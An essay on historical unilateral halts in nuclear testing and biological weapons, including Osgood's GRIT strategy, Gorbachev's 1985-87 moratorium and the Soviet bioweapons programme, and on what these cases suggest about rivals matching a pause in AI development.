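The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, after one day's notice. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that the United States had tested over a hundred weapons and the Soviet Union had tested 70. American officials thought the Soviets also wanted warheads that used less nuclear material. The Soviet Union was behind and therefore had more to gain by breaking the halt, but the United States was close to breaking it too. A scientific panel had told President Kennedy that there was no urgent need to test, yet in early August he said that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviets. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961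 and 1962.

A treaty followed in 1963, but it banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Americans had wanted eight to ten inspections a year to police a ban on underground tests, but the Soviets would accept only two or three, and underground testing continued for decades.

### Osgood's small steps

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of such standoffs in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. A country would announce a small conciliatory step, invite its rival to reply in kind, and carry out the step on schedule even without a promise in return. If the rival replied in kind, the next step could be larger. If the rival took advantage, the country would retaliate, but only enough to restore the balance. The strategy is known as Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in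 Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

Small steps limit what the first mover can lose, and announcing them makes it easier for the rival to check whether the first mover keeps its word. The arms control scholar Sarah Bidgood notes that Osgood's later criteria, from 1980, put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if its rival defects. She also cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival that has reciprocated several small steps may still cheat when the stakes rise.

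In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Khrushchev praised the speech, and eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. This seemed to prove Osgood right that one side's restraint could lead the other to reciprocate. Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book, though this doesn't show that he read it. The treaty can't be attributed to the speech alone, because the leaders had already been working towards an agreement in secret messages and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.

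Laboratory experiments can separate the strategy from such events. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. One program followed Osgood's strategy, with a statement of intent, an announcement before each choice and some retaliation when the other side exploited it. Another made deceitful announcements, and a third copied the other player's last move. In experiments of this kind, Osgood's strategy has generally produced more cooperation than the alternatives. But Lindskold and Collins used four programs, so only about eight groups and eight individuals faced each one. The players also had little at stake and could see every move, whereas a government or company often has to guess what its rival has done.

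### The halt that the United States refused to match

In July 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times, to 19 months in total. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) counts more than 20 American tests in that time.

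American seismographs could detect large Soviet tests, but the United States still had no inspectors on Soviet soil, so many in the Reagan administration were sceptical of any halt without verification. They also remembered 1961 and, according to a former ambassador, were determined "never to be taken in again".

They thought the motive was propaganda, partly because Gorbachev went public only a day after writing privately to Reagan. Some also believed that the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests beforehand. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished testing and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. A commenter raised a similar suspicion about Anthropic's November 2026 delay, asking whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining.

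The United States also had more to gain by continuing. It had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, while the Soviet programme had slowed, and Reagan wanted to protect his planned missile defence system. His concern had some basis, since a Soviet document from 1986 describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons.

In early December 1985, Gorbachev wrote that American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that this offer persuaded Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a ban, and Reagan proposed that experts from both sides meet to discuss verification. But later that month he concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. Talks on testing began in Geneva in July 1986, according to the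 Federation of American Scientists. That August, however, a State Department spokesman repeated that a halt was not in American security interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing was becoming hard to defend in Moscow. According to an American government analysis from August 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public. In December, senior officials recommended ending it in a secret paper, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986). They counted 23 American tests and warned that continuing the halt might harm Soviet security. They proposed resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and stopping again whenever the United States did. The halt ended after the United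 States tested in February.

The moratorium did not lead to a joint halt at the time. In 1988, each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site, and two older treaties limiting the size of tests came into force in 1990. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped by putting testing back on the agenda. RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* asks whether arms control in those years succeeded because of unilateral steps or despite them. Relations were improving for many other reasons, so the moratorium's contribution is hard to measure.

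A later Soviet halt went better. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts to American nuclear forces, and Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts of his own and a one-year halt to testing. The testing halt prompted a law that stopped American tests in October 1992, and they have not resumed. By then, both countries had finished modernising their strategic forces, the Soviet Union badly needed to save money, and Bush had briefed Gorbachev before announcing his cuts. Bidgood and Revill conclude that rivals are more likely to match a halt when they are at similar stages of development and the step requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse, though they caution against generalising from so few cases.

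### Biological weapons after 1969

By the late 1960s, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). In November 1969, President Nixon gave up America's and limited future work to defence. The United States lost little by this, because it had a large nuclear arsenal and its scientific advisers considered biological weapons slow and unreliable on the battlefield.

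The Soviet Union could see much of what followed. The United States began destroying its stocks in July 1971 and let the press watch. In August 1972, it showed the Soviet health minister a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, though he complained that the visit was superficial. In any case, the evidence came too late to affect the Soviet decision to build a much larger programme using genetic engineering, which Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates to between 1969 and 1971.

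Soviet officials probably held different beliefs about American compliance. Scientists in the programme told Zilinskas and a colleague that in briefings the KGB, the Soviet security service, had described American weapons work as continuing. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known this was false, but that military intelligence habitually exaggerated American threats to win money for weapons. The general in charge of the programme probably argued that the Americans had moved the work to companies and universities.

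American intelligence may have made the distrust worse. According to Bangor Daily News (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme suggests that American agents spread false stories that a secret American programme had continued after 1969. The Soviets may have greatly expanded their anthrax production as a result.

Nixon's decision could also have persuaded the Soviets that the weapons weren't worth having, much as drug companies learned from a competitor's failure. Some Soviet defence officials already thought so, and Zilinskas suggests that the decision may have strengthened their view. They lost the argument to people who had more to gain from a weapons programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and found that the leadership would pay for weapons but not for medicines. The military hoped for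 weapons that no adversary knew about or could defend against.

Most of this account is informed inference, because the Soviet documents remain secret and the scientists who talked had no part in the highest decisions. It also does not show that the American halt caused the expansion. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the new biotechnology and fear of similar American efforts. None of the six is an opportunity created by the American withdrawal.

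The halt looked like a diplomatic success. The Soviet Union dropped its insistence on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was already violating. The treaty's verification provisions were weak, and the West learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after a scientist defected in 1989. When Britain and the United States protested in 1990, the Soviet Union denied everything. According to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, a deputy foreign minister admitted to the official who delivered the draft denial that none of it was true.

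### How far the cases apply to AI

None of the powers that stopped first gave up a lead it badly wanted to keep. The Soviet Union was behind in 1958 and had slowed its modernisation by 1985, while the United States saw little use for biological weapons in 1969. A leading AI developer that stopped for months would give up much more. That should make its restraint more convincing to rivals, but it would also give them more to gain by carrying on.

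AI research is harder to observe than nuclear testing. American sensors picked up the first Soviet test of 1961 almost as soon as it happened, but nothing similar reveals the start of a training run. An AI laboratory is more like a biological one, where civilian and dangerous work use the same equipment. The Soviet biological weapons programme hid behind an organisation that appeared to make ordinary biotechnology products, and the West took well over a decade to learn what it was doing. Models of monitoring suggest that joint restraint is easier when each side learns quickly what the other is doing. A secret project at an American AI company would probably come out sooner than the Soviet programme did, because its staff can resign and talk, but a secret state project might stay hidden as long.

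AI might also harm whoever builds it. A developer that expects to lose control of its next model therefore has a selfish reason to stop. Neither superpower had that reason to stop nuclear testing, because neither feared that one more test would destroy it. Biological weapons are more like AI in this respect, and Nixon warned of their "potentially uncontrollable consequences". But the Soviet programme had already continued after an accident. In 1937, the deputy director of its main institute unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island. A rival that has an accident with AI may likewise improve its containment and carry on.

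AI also changes faster. Seven months passed between the Soviet announcement of 1958 and the joint halt. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would nearly quadruple in that time, and a leader that waited that long for its rivals to respond could lose its whole lead.

Finally, many AI developers are private companies. They can't sign treaties, and they answer more to investors and customers than to the world opinion that moved Eisenhower. But the US government could order all American developers to slow down and could send in inspectors. Nobody could do that to the two superpowers, so the weapons cases are a better guide to how China might respond to an American slowdown than to how OpenAI might respond to one by Anthropic.
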